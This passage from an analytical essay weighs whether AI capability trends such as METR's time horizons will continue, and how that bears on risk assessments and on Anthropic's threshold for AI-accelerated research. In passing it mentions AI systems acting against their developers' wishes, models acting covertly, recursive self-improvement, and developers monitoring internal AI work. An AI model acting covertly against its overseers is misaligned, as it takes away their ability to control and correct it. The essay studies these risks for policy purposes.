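Alexander mentions both 2017 and 2019 as possible starting dates. The last row starts from the change of pace in 2024. The answers range from 10% to 69%, and somebody who knows nothing about AI has no way to choose among them.

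A forecaster also has to count a trend's age from when its doubling time began. The four-month doubling time dates from 2024. If it holds, a horizon of 16 hours in the spring of 2026 will grow to a working year by August 2028, 20 months from now, and a trend that is two and a half years old has a 60% chance of lasting that long. The seven-month doubling time dates from 2019. It would reach the same milestone in the spring of 2030, and a seven-year-old trend has a 67% chance of lasting until then. With an exponent of 2, the chances fall to 36% and 45%. Lindy's law therefore doesn't establish that AI will reach the milestone on schedule, but it doesn't support treating that possibility as remote either.

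Ord's mathematics also gives a reason for caution about extrapolation. The law holds even if the risk of ending rises over time, provided that it rises no faster than some power of time. The law fails if the risk rises exponentially, as the risk of death does for adult humans. AI developers have been multiplying their computing power every year. If the risk of running into a limit grows in proportion to the computing power they use, it also grows exponentially, and the trend having lasted seven years is no longer a reason to expect it to last seven more.

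### Where a probability of catastrophe could come from

Sceptics have a stronger argument against forecasts of disaster than against forecasts of test scores. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could convince a doubter that the chance of AI causing human extinction is, say, 10%. They consider and reject induction from past cases, deduction from a theory and the judgement of a skilled forecaster.

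Induction needs a reference class, a set of similar past cases. A car insurer has records of many similar drivers, and choosing a different set of records might change its estimate of a driver's risk by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

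Scientists can use deduction to assess the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts depends on size, so they can estimate how often an asteroid larger than any yet observed would strike. This extrapolates far beyond the data, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept it because the system is purely physical. AI risk, by contrast, depends on technology and politics, for which nobody has a comparable theory.

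Forecasters must therefore rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, after months of trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 3%, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the organisers' chart. Their written reasons contained few quantitative models, and Narayanan and Kapoor found those reasons no better founded than anyone else's speculation.

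A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either, because ordinary scoring barely penalises exaggerating small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who does too but never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answer different questions, spanning the full range of probabilities, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one scores higher. They conclude that nobody could detect the fault in practice.

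This overstates the difficulty. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 110,000 questions are enough. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,100 are enough, which an ambitious tournament could manage. But those questions would be about other kinds of rare events, and we would still have to assume that skill at predicting them carries over to predicting extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on near-term questions and estimates of extinction risk, which gives us little reason to assume that.

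Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of justification on those who raise the alarm. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Those who want to restrict AI development rely on high estimates of risk, so they have to justify those estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they set this aside because nobody is using low estimates to justify restrictions.

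This is a rule for governments, and it doesn't show that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and claim that restrictions on AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. A reader objected below the essay that uncertainty also counts against this claim. If we can't estimate the risk, it is hard to see how we could be confident about which policies raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor later defended the claim at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that keeping powerful models in a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure, which makes society less resilient. That is a reason to doubt restrictions, but it needs evidence as much as the claim that restrictions would help.

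Their argument also mostly doesn't dispute the capability trends. They accept forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects, and say that a forecaster who has predicted such milestones well deserves some trust about later ones. They object to drawing conclusions about the world from test scores.

### How much evidence does fast growth need?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad applies the burden of proof earlier in the argument, to the claim that self-improving AI will rapidly become far more intelligent than any human. This requires growth that keeps speeding up for a long time, and he argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence. He also gives reasons to expect that growth will not keep speeding up: good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and physical resources run out.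 Large increases in computing power have also often produced only modest gains in what computers can do.

Suppose someone starts out giving sustained acceleration a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99. To bring them to even odds, the evidence would have to be 99 times as probable if the acceleration is real as it would be otherwise. The LessWrong re-analysis of METR's data found that accelerating curves, a steady exponential and an S-curve all fit about equally well. Such data leave the odds roughly unchanged, so people who start at 1% and at 50% should each stay close to where they began.

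Thorstad's argument therefore works well against predictions of infinite growth, but it is much weaker against predictions of two or three more years of steady doubling. One of his own examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Sustaining it took about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Ideas did get harder to find, but the doubling went on for decades because companies kept adding researchers. Steady exponential improvement is fairly common in technology, although time horizons have grown unusually fast.

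### What stays the same when nothing changes

It is harder than it sounds for a sceptic to avoid all this by assuming that things will stay as they are. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if somebody examines them before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they lead to conflicting predictions about the first emerald examined after that date.

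Any series of measurements has the same problem. Every time horizon METR has published fits both the rule "doubles every few months" and the rule "doubles every few months until December 2026 and then stops growing". More data from before December 2026 can't distinguish between these rules. Goodman answered that we rightly prefer terms that have been used successfully in past predictions, such as "green" over "grue". This favours simple curves over ones with an arbitrary date built in, but it doesn't choose between an exponential and an S-curve, because scientists have long used both successfully.

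The puzzle is also a problem for the sceptic, because "no change" can mean several things. One example is a forecast made two years ahead from the spring of 2026, when the horizon was 16 hours.

| What stays the same | Horizon in spring 2028 |
|---|---|
| The horizon itself | 16 hours |
| The gain per month (84 minutes, as between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6) | about 50 hours |
| The doubling time since 2019 (seven months) | about 170 hours |
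| The doubling time since 2024 (four months) | about 1,000 hours |

Each row assumes that something stays constant. The top row looks cautious only if we have already decided that the horizon should stay constant, and it predicts that an industry which has improved its models every year will abruptly stop improving them.

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks the search for a general default is a mistake. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he argues that whether we can generalise from past cases depends on facts about the subject, not on a universal rule. If a few samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, we can conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of an element generally share their physical properties. An argument of exactly the same form fails for wax, even if a few samples all melt at 91°C, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

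By this standard, our knowledge of the computing power, algorithms and money behind the AI trend is what supports extending it. Whitfill and colleagues try to supply such facts with their model, which forecasts slower progress than the bare curve does. Lindy's law, which is meant for people who know nothing, supplies none. A forecast that AI will level off soon also needs such facts, and on Norton's view, a sceptic can't get them from the general truth that all growth ends.

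### Two records that point in different directions

People who agree to go by past experience still have to decide which past cases to compare with. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in a passage Narayanan and Kapoor quote, gives the example of a Greek exit from the euro. No country had ever left the euro, but a forecaster could treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and each class has its own base rate.

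In AI, one record is the run of rising test scores. Another, which some sceptics prefer, is the long list of technologies that people expected to bring disaster but that did much less harm. Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord connects to Lindy's law, says that after *n* repetitions without an exception, the chance of an exception next time is 1/(*n* + 2). After seven years of growth, the chance that growth stops next year is 1/9, or 11%. If a hundred alarms about technology had all proved false, the chance that the next one is true would be 1/102, or about 1%. The same rule can therefore be used to predict continued rapid progress and to argue that the results are unlikely to be disastrous.

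These two conclusions are compatible, because one is about what AI will be able to do and the other is about harm. The probability of a catastrophe caused by very capable AI is the probability that such AI arrives multiplied by the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. A sceptic can accept the whole capability trend and argue that the second probability is small. This position is easier to defend than denying the trend, but it needs a good record of past alarms, which would be hard to assemble.

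- People remember the ridiculous alarms. A fair list would also include the scientists who warned in the 1920s that leaded petrol would poison people, and who were right.
- Some alarms fail because people listen. In 1974, two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. Counting this as a false alarm would treat a successful warning as evidence against warnings.
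- No list compiled by humans can include a correct prediction of human extinction, so a perfect record of survival is what we would see whether the risk had been high or low.

The record of alarms also mixes very different claims. Most were about local or gradual harm, and it isn't obvious that they are relevant to systems that act on their own. People who fear AI say that it differs from earlier technologies in this way, while sceptics answer that people have said something similar about many inventions. Neither record is enough to settle this, because the dispute is about whether AI belongs in the same class as those technologies.

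### Can a sceptic avoid giving a number?

Expecting AI to level off is a forecast, so anyone who expects it is making a judgement about probabilities. If they don't give a date or a level, others can't check the forecast, but it still implies that a horizon of 1,000 hours in 2028 is unlikely.

Suspending judgement may be hard to do in practice, even if it looks safer than making a prediction. According to Monton and Kierland, the philosopher Elliott Sober argues against Gott that without data about how long a kind of thing lasts, we should make no prediction until we get some. They find nothing irrational in this but doubt that anyone can live by it. They imagine two geysers, one that started seconds ago and one that has been shooting for a million years or more. If Sober knew nothing else about geysers, he would have to be equally unsurprised to see either one stop. Likewise, someone who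 truly suspends judgement about AI should find a horizon of 16 hours in 2028 no less surprising than one of 1,000 hours. Most people who say they have no view would probably be surprised by one of the two.

A less demanding option is to give a range. When a commenter asked Weatherson how likely it was that a catastrophe would cut Australia's population below four million within a century, he said he was sure the chance of avoiding this was above one half, but that we shouldn't derive a precise figure from ignorance. A sceptic could likewise adopt the range from 10% to 69% in the table above. They wouldn't have to accept Alexander's 22%, but they couldn't be nearly certain either that the trend is about to end or that it will last.

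People who ask for more evidence before anyone acts don't have to state a probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are worth having even if the risk is negligible, and a government can adopt those without settling the argument. The same reader who objected to their confidence points out that the policies should also be good enough if the risk is high, and to check that, the government has to say what "high" could mean.

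Norton's *Cosmic Confusions* (2010) distinguishes evidence that fails to support a claim from evidence that supports its opposite. METR's data may fail to show that time horizons will reach a working year by 2028, but that isn't evidence that they won't.

Suspending judgement about AI progress can have the same practical effect as expecting none. Suppose two officials must decide this month whether to pay for stronger defences against AI-run cyberattacks. One expects no further progress, and the other has no view and is waiting. If neither pays, the networks are equally exposed. The undecided official should still want longer and harder tests of new models, which the other has little reason to buy. If the undecided official won't pay for the tests either, they are acting as if they expected no change.

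## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

A new test of AI models is worth funding only if the two views imply different probabilities for its results. The usual measure of this difference is the likelihood ratio, the probability of a result on one view divided by its probability on the other. If a result has a 60% chance under steady doubling and a 20% chance under levelling off, seeing it triples the odds in favour of steady doubling. Even an impressive result leaves the odds unchanged if it has a 60% chance under both views.

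People who suspend judgement spread their probability over many possible results. They give less to the result that occurs than someone whose narrower forecast proves right, so their forecasts score worse.

### What another year of time horizons could show

Suppose the working week Faisal reports for the best models of November 2026 means a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. One forecast is that the horizon doubles every four months. Another is that it is halfway up an S-curve with a ceiling of 80 hours and will have nearly flattened a year later. That ceiling is close to the limit in Ge and colleagues' two-part model, which leaves room for fewer than two doublings after June 2026.

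Suppose also that the errors in METR's readings follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If a reading lands exactly where steady doubling puts it, the likelihood ratio is

e^(*d*² / 2σ²)

Here *d* is the gap between the two forecasts and σ is the standard deviation of the error, both in doublings. METR's usual error of a factor of two in either direction gives a σ of about 0.5, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours) gives about 0.93.

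| Reading in | Steady doubling | Levelling off | Ratio if σ = 0.5 | Ratio if σ = 0.93 | Ratio if the starting value is equally uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 80 hours | 53 hours | 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| July 2027 | 160 | 64 | 33 | 3 | 1.7 |
| November 2027 | 320 | 71 | 12,000 | 15 | 4 |

With METR's historical accuracy, eight months would be nearly enough to decide between steady doubling and levelling off. With errors as large as those for Opus 4.6, a full year gives a ratio of 15, or only 4 if the 40-hour starting point is just as uncertain. A ratio of 4 moves someone at even odds to 80% confidence in steady doubling, and someone 80% sure of levelling off to even odds. The actual ratio is probably between those in the last two columns, because METR notes that errors are somewhat smaller when comparing one model with another.

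The calculation still overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats both forecasts as exact. If AI progress is as erratic as the fast-improving technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, a one-year forecast typically misses by 1.8 doublings. Using that figure for σ lowers the ratio after a year to about 2.

### Observations worth waiting for

The table lists five observations that could separate continued growth from levelling off, with rough dates.

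| Observation | If growth continues | If it levels off | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons on a suite with many month-long tasks | about 320 hours | under 80 hours | late 2027 |
| Repeated tests on one real project | AI is the better value up to about $26,000 | the limit stays at a few thousand dollars | mid-2027 |
| Time horizons around the planned slowdown in compute | growth slows only after compute does | growth slows while compute is still rising fast | 2028–2029 |
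| Measures built from different tasks | all keep rising | all bend at about the same time | end of 2027 |
| Text-prediction scores of base models | they keep improving and bring new abilities | each gain needs far more compute | 2027 |

The first observation needs a suite with enough very long tasks. Otherwise, the best models will all score near the top of the suite whether or not they are still improving. Researchers also have to run older models on the new tasks, or a jump in scores could come from the change in tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and METR says the new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. It left out the others partly because companies had withdrawn some of them. This check gets harder as companies withdraw more old models.

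The real project in the second row is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers have cut a training run from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps. The Decoder reports that METR started its AI models from record 78, set in March 2026, so it could start later models from the same place. If the expenditure horizon doubled every four months, the best result would rise from $3,300 to about $26,000 in a year. METR would have to raise its limit of $10,000 per run to see this. It would also have to rule out memorisation, because the contest is public and a newer model's training data may include descriptions of later records. A similar private project would give a cleaner result. OpenAI could also provide cleaner evidence by reporting its agents' success on a fixed mix of research tasks.

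A slowdown in compute growth would help to separate three positions. Whitfill and colleagues expect growth in time horizons to slow within months of compute growth, so on their account it would slow around 2028. If it slows in 2027, while compute is still growing quickly, that favours sceptics such as Marcus, who expect present methods to reach their limits. If it doesn't slow even after compute growth does, something else is driving progress, and the leading candidate would be AI doing its own research.

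The first model trained after a pause would be more informative than the pause itself, since everyone expects scores to stall while nobody trains new models. If research on algorithms had continued during the pause and was the main driver of progress, that model should score near the old trend line. If large training runs matter more, the trend should resume from where it stopped, delayed by about the length of the pause. If the new model barely improves on the old one, that would be evidence that progress is levelling off.

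### When several trends agree

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. It considers how far different forecasting methods support one another. The researchers write that independent trends raise confidence when they converge, and that divergence signals uncertainty. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which the researchers then checked and revised.

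Benchmarks are hard to treat as independent because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, many share the same flaws, such as leaked questions and tuning by developers. GPT-4, for instance, correctly guessed a missing answer option on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen the questions before.

Shared errors quickly reduce the value of extra measures. If *n* measures each have an error variance of σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, their average has a variance of

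σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

With ten measures and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.55σ², so the ten together are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

The review itself may underestimate this problem. It rates the shift towards earlier dates for human-level AI as a highly robust signal because surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved the same way. The median date on the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But the forecasters read the same benchmark results, and the review acknowledges that they share social networks and incentives with AI companies, so part of their agreement comes from counting the same evidence several times.

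A measure that uses different tasks and runs the models differently provides a better check. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now put GPT-6 Astra at 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK's AI Security Institute got 30 minutes on mathematics alone. Astra is near the limit of what the researchers' tasks can measure, so their estimate is rough, but even its lower bound of 8 minutes is above the level forecast for 2028. This result is hard to reconcile with a general levelling off in 2026, though it doesn't answer the objection that the trends cover only a narrow range of work.

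Results from other domains could test that objection. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to self-driving and computer use, though with less reliable data. METR's note on the limits of its method gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from autumn 2025, a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. If that doubled every four months, it would reach about two hours by autumn 2027. If the coffee-making horizon instead stays at a few minutes while software horizons reach weeks, the trend is real but limited to certain kinds of task.

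### OpenAI's text-prediction series

In November 2026, OpenAI published perplexity scores for its base models, taken before any reasoning training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Measuring them requires no human testers or suite of tasks. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

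The score, called log-perplexity or loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. A lower score is better. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, e^(−score) is the typical probability the model gave to the correct token.

| Base model | Loss | Typical probability | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
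|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | "further transformative capabilities", not specified |

The loss stayed flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 while the time horizon grew about a hundredfold, so anyone who relied on the loss alone would have been misled. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was short of time and under pressure from competitors when it developed GPT-5, so it put its effort into the later training of a smaller model. Zvi points out that GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had already scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. A sceptic who took the flat loss for a technical limit would therefore have been wrong, because it was partly the result of a business decision.

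A future flattening of the loss curve would also be hard to interpret, because no model can predict text perfectly and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the avoidable error if that minimum is 0.6, but only 15% if it is 0.3. OpenAI expects the loss to fall more slowly near the minimum, while each small drop brings a larger gain in ability. If OpenAI is right, a flattening curve could mean either that research has stalled or that models are about to improve a great deal.

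Pachocki's forecast for the 0.68–0.70 range isn't yet a test. He says he doesn't know which abilities will appear there, so almost any impressive result would fit the forecast. OpenAI could make it one by naming, in advance, tasks that models at 0.76 fail and models at 0.69 should pass.

Microsoft's MAI-2 Base may provide an earlier test. It scored 0.819 on the same text with the same tokeniser, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the loss is as good a guide to ability as Pachocki thinks, MAI-2 should perform about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol after similar further training. Such comparisons are rare because companies usually use different data and tokenisers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also cites Google DeepMind researchers who say that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

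The series could also show whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. Pachocki thinks a rush of AI-driven discoveries in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. If it does, the loss should fall much faster than the growth in compute would explain. Outsiders could check this only if OpenAI published the compute used for each model.

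### Evidence that fits both views

Some of the evidence people cite most often has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

- A single new record. In the example above, the horizon rises from 40 to 53 hours by March 2027 even if it is levelling off, so both views predict a record. After Opus 4.6 set one, Lee reports, METR's David Rein urged people to take the warning that the measurement was "extremely noisy" literally.
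- A saturated benchmark. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many later models bunched in the high 80s, which they would have done whether or not they were improving, because the test had little room left at the top.
- An embarrassing failure. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours fails about half of all 40-hour tasks, and may fail much shorter ones in other fields.
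- Heavy investment. Companies might spend this much because they expect powerful AI soon, or because they can't risk letting a competitor get there first.
- Weak productivity statistics. Electricity took decades to raise factory output measurably, so slow economic effects are compatible with rapid technical progress as well as with a stall.

The next generation of training runs may cost $10 billion or more, and both sides expect the resulting models to do better on benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest watching whether these models can also handle unfamiliar problems, such as reasoning about causes in situations unlike their training data. They concede that nobody yet has a reliable way to distinguish real generalisation from sophisticated imitation.

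### What people have committed to

Few writers on either side say in advance what would change their minds. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* does, and one of its conditions is that METR's results hold up. Nathan Witkin's essay in Transformer states no such condition, but his objections imply that he would need to see task lengths still growing fast when the human times come from people who know the code and when people rather than programs judge the work.

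Sarma and colleagues would abandon the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems completed several-week software projects on their own or substantially automated more than half of AI research. The first condition is more useful because the second could be met without progress speeding up. As they acknowledge in their review, companies might need more automation just to keep progress at its present pace.

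Several dated forecasts are still open.

| Forecast | Made by | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon above 100 hours, if METR can measure it | Cotra | December 2026 |
| Horizon of years to decades on easily checked software tasks | Redwood Research | end of 2026 |
| "Powerful AI" | Anthropic | early 2027 |
| Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo | end of 2027 |
| Time horizons return to a slower pace | *METR Time Horizons* | end of 2027 |
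| 50% time horizon of 167 hours, a working month | METR | 2030 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem | Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, with a quarter at about 81% and another quarter at about 30% | 2040 |

METR's forecast for 2030 can now be used to test whether growth is levelling off. From 40 hours, the time horizon needs about two more doublings to reach 167 hours. That would happen in the summer of 2027 if it doubles every four months, and in early 2028 if it doubles every seven. It would take until 2030 only if growth slowed to one doubling every year and a half or longer.

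The Millennium question could resolve early if mathematicians accept OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. That result would favour the more confident quarter of the panel on how fast AI is advancing in mathematics, by 81 to 30, or 2.7 to 1.

Marcus has also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. If AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. The tasks include writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and producing a Pulitzer-quality book, so the result may depend partly on the judges' taste. The odds favour Marcus if he thinks there is even a 9% chance that AI falls short, so he could take the bet even if he expected AI to succeed. Brundage needs to be at least 91% confident that AI will succeed for the odds to favour him.

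## How does the choice change risk assessments and decisions?

A capability measure, such as a time horizon of 40 hours, is only one input to a risk assessment. Assessors also have to estimate what people or AI systems would do with the ability, whether anything would stop them, and how much damage would follow. Extrapolators and sceptics disagree mainly about when abilities will arrive, and this disagreement affects some policy decisions but not others.

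### From a curve to a risk

We can write the expected harm over some period as a product:

expected harm = P(capability arrives) × P(harmful use) × P(safeguards fail) × size of the harm

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. "Harmful use" covers both people misusing an AI system and a system acting against its developers' wishes.

A capability trend directly informs only the first factor. METR's curve may indicate when AI could carry out a cyberattack that would take an expert a month, but it doesn't show how many people would try one, how well hospitals protect their networks, or how much harm an outage would cause.

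Developers also separate these steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the expected harm from their known faults is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the catastrophes it considers. A steeper capability trend would weaken the first claim, but the other two depend mostly on different evidence. Anthropic also lists the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow, which nobody could predict by extrapolating a smooth curve.

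Disagreement about the later factors can matter more than disagreement about the trend. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. If the superforecasters had given dangerous AI a one in three chance of arriving by then, convincing them that it was certain to arrive would have raised their figure to 1.1%, still well under half of the experts'. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that forecasters were especially short of quantitative models for what would happen after someone had built powerful AI.

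The factors affect one another. If AI improves quickly, developers have less time to build and test safeguards, so the safeguards are more likely to fail. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* makes this point about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps to build its successors, so each new model arrives sooner and leaves less time to check that it is safe. A government can therefore use an extrapolation to estimate how long it has to prepare, but not how well it will use that time.

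### Three officials and an 18-month project

Suppose a government could build better defences against AI-run cyberattacks. They would cost *C* and prevent a loss of *L* if a serious attack came. With *p* as the probability of needing them, building them is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

If the defences cost $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage, the government should build them when *p* is above 5%. *L* counts only the damage the defences would prevent, so if they worked half as well, *p* would have to be above 10%.

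The work takes 18 months, and the government can either start in December 2026 or reconsider a year later. Starting now means the defences are ready in mid-2028 instead of mid-2029, so it helps only if the dangerous capability arrives within 30 months. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) and today's horizon is 40 hours, the figure used in the previous section. The horizon must then double 5.6 times to reach the dangerous level. Three officials estimate the chance that this happens within 30 months.

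- The extrapolator believes in the four-month doubling time and expects 7.5 doublings in 30 months. Farmer and Lafond's formula suggests a typical error of about three doublings over that period, which gives a 73% chance. With a seven-month doubling time, the chance would be 33%.
- The official who expects a levelling off gives the four-month trend a one in ten chance of continuing, and so arrives at 7%.
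- The official who suspends judgement won't choose between these figures and accepts anything from 7% to 73%.

All three think that if AI reaches this level, there is a 20% chance that somebody will use it for a serious attack that existing defences fail to stop. Multiplying their probabilities that AI reaches this level by 20% gives values of *p* of 15%, 1.5%, and anything in between.

| Cost of the defences | Build if *p* is above | Extrapolator (15%) | Expects levelling off (1.5%) | Suspends judgement (1.5–15%) |
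|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 1% | build | build | build |
| $1 billion | 5% | build | wait | undecided |
| $5 billion | 25% | wait | wait | wait |

The officials disagree only when the cost is between 1.5% and 15% of the loss. Below that range, even someone who is fairly sure that AI will level off should pay, and above it, even someone confident that the trend will continue shouldn't.

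A disagreement about the later steps could offset the one about the trend. If the extrapolator put the chance of a serious attack at 2% instead of 20%, their *p* would also be 1.5%, and they would make the same choices as the official who expects a levelling off.

The rule somewhat understates the case for starting now, because it treats the whole cost of the defences as money saved by waiting. A government that waits a year may still have to pay for them.

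When the defences cost $1 billion, the undecided official could also pay for preparation first. Suppose spending $50 million now on design and recruitment would cut the remaining work from 18 months to 12. The official could then wait six months for more evidence and still finish in mid-2028. The preparation costs a twentieth of the full price, and choosing it requires the official to accept only that growth might continue.

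### How early an alarm has to sound

Work on safeguards has to start before AI reaches a dangerous level, and how far below that level depends on how fast capabilities are growing. Many people who distrust forecasts would rather wait until tests show that AI has reached the dangerous level, but if the safeguards take 18 months to build, this leaves everyone exposed for 18 months.

If time horizons double every four months, they grow 23-fold in 18 months. To have defences ready when the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, the government has to start work on them when it reaches about 88 hours. Starting from 40 hours, the horizon would reach 88 around April 2027. If horizons double every seven months, they grow sixfold in 18 months, so the government can wait until the horizon reaches about 340 hours, in September 2028.

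An official who expects no further growth could set the alarm at the danger level. One who suspends judgement still has to choose a level, and any level gives enough warning only up to some rate of growth. An official who sets it at 340 hours is assuming that time horizons won't double much faster than every seven months, but they have done so since 2024.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company plans to take as its models improve, contains a threshold based directly on a trend. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating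 the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The words "or expects" allow an extrapolation to trigger the threshold before any measurement does, and this appears to have happened in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents. In the report that accompanied Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a stock-market filing the next day, Anthropic said the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

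Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. But a company that demanded direct observation would have reached only the first conclusion.

A fixed threshold is hard to apply when the measurements are this uncertain. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, which is consistent with the claim but not very reassuring. METR's later headline figure was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, judges that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

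Whether 40% is enough depends on what the threshold is for. Under the rule in the decision example, an early warning that leads to easy precautions should come well before anyone is sure, while stopping a company's research requires more certainty.

Anthropic plans to respond mostly with security measures, which 80,000 Hours describes as making the models harder to steal and monitoring everything that happens inside the company's AI development. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. Five days earlier, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised to report where Anthropic stands relative to its policy and what new safety and security steps it will take.

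### METR's objections in May 2026

Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February 2026, was more sceptical about acceleration. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6.

In its May review, METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. The survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and METR had found in its own research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, the argument didn't account for the possibility that a model unable to replace researchers could still speed up their work a great deal, and so shorten the time until a more dangerous model arrives.

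METR recommended that Anthropic report other kinds of evidence, including leading indicators, which change before the risk does. The February report did draw on internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this evidence was not public.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. By May, there was other evidence, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in a key domain. This evidence suggested that the model could not do the research in such domains. Months of uneventful use can reasonably support confidence in an old model, but a company deciding whether to release a new one doesn't have that evidence yet.

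METR's objection to the survey should also apply when the answers support the opposite conclusion. In November, METR did discount the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported.

### What other frameworks require

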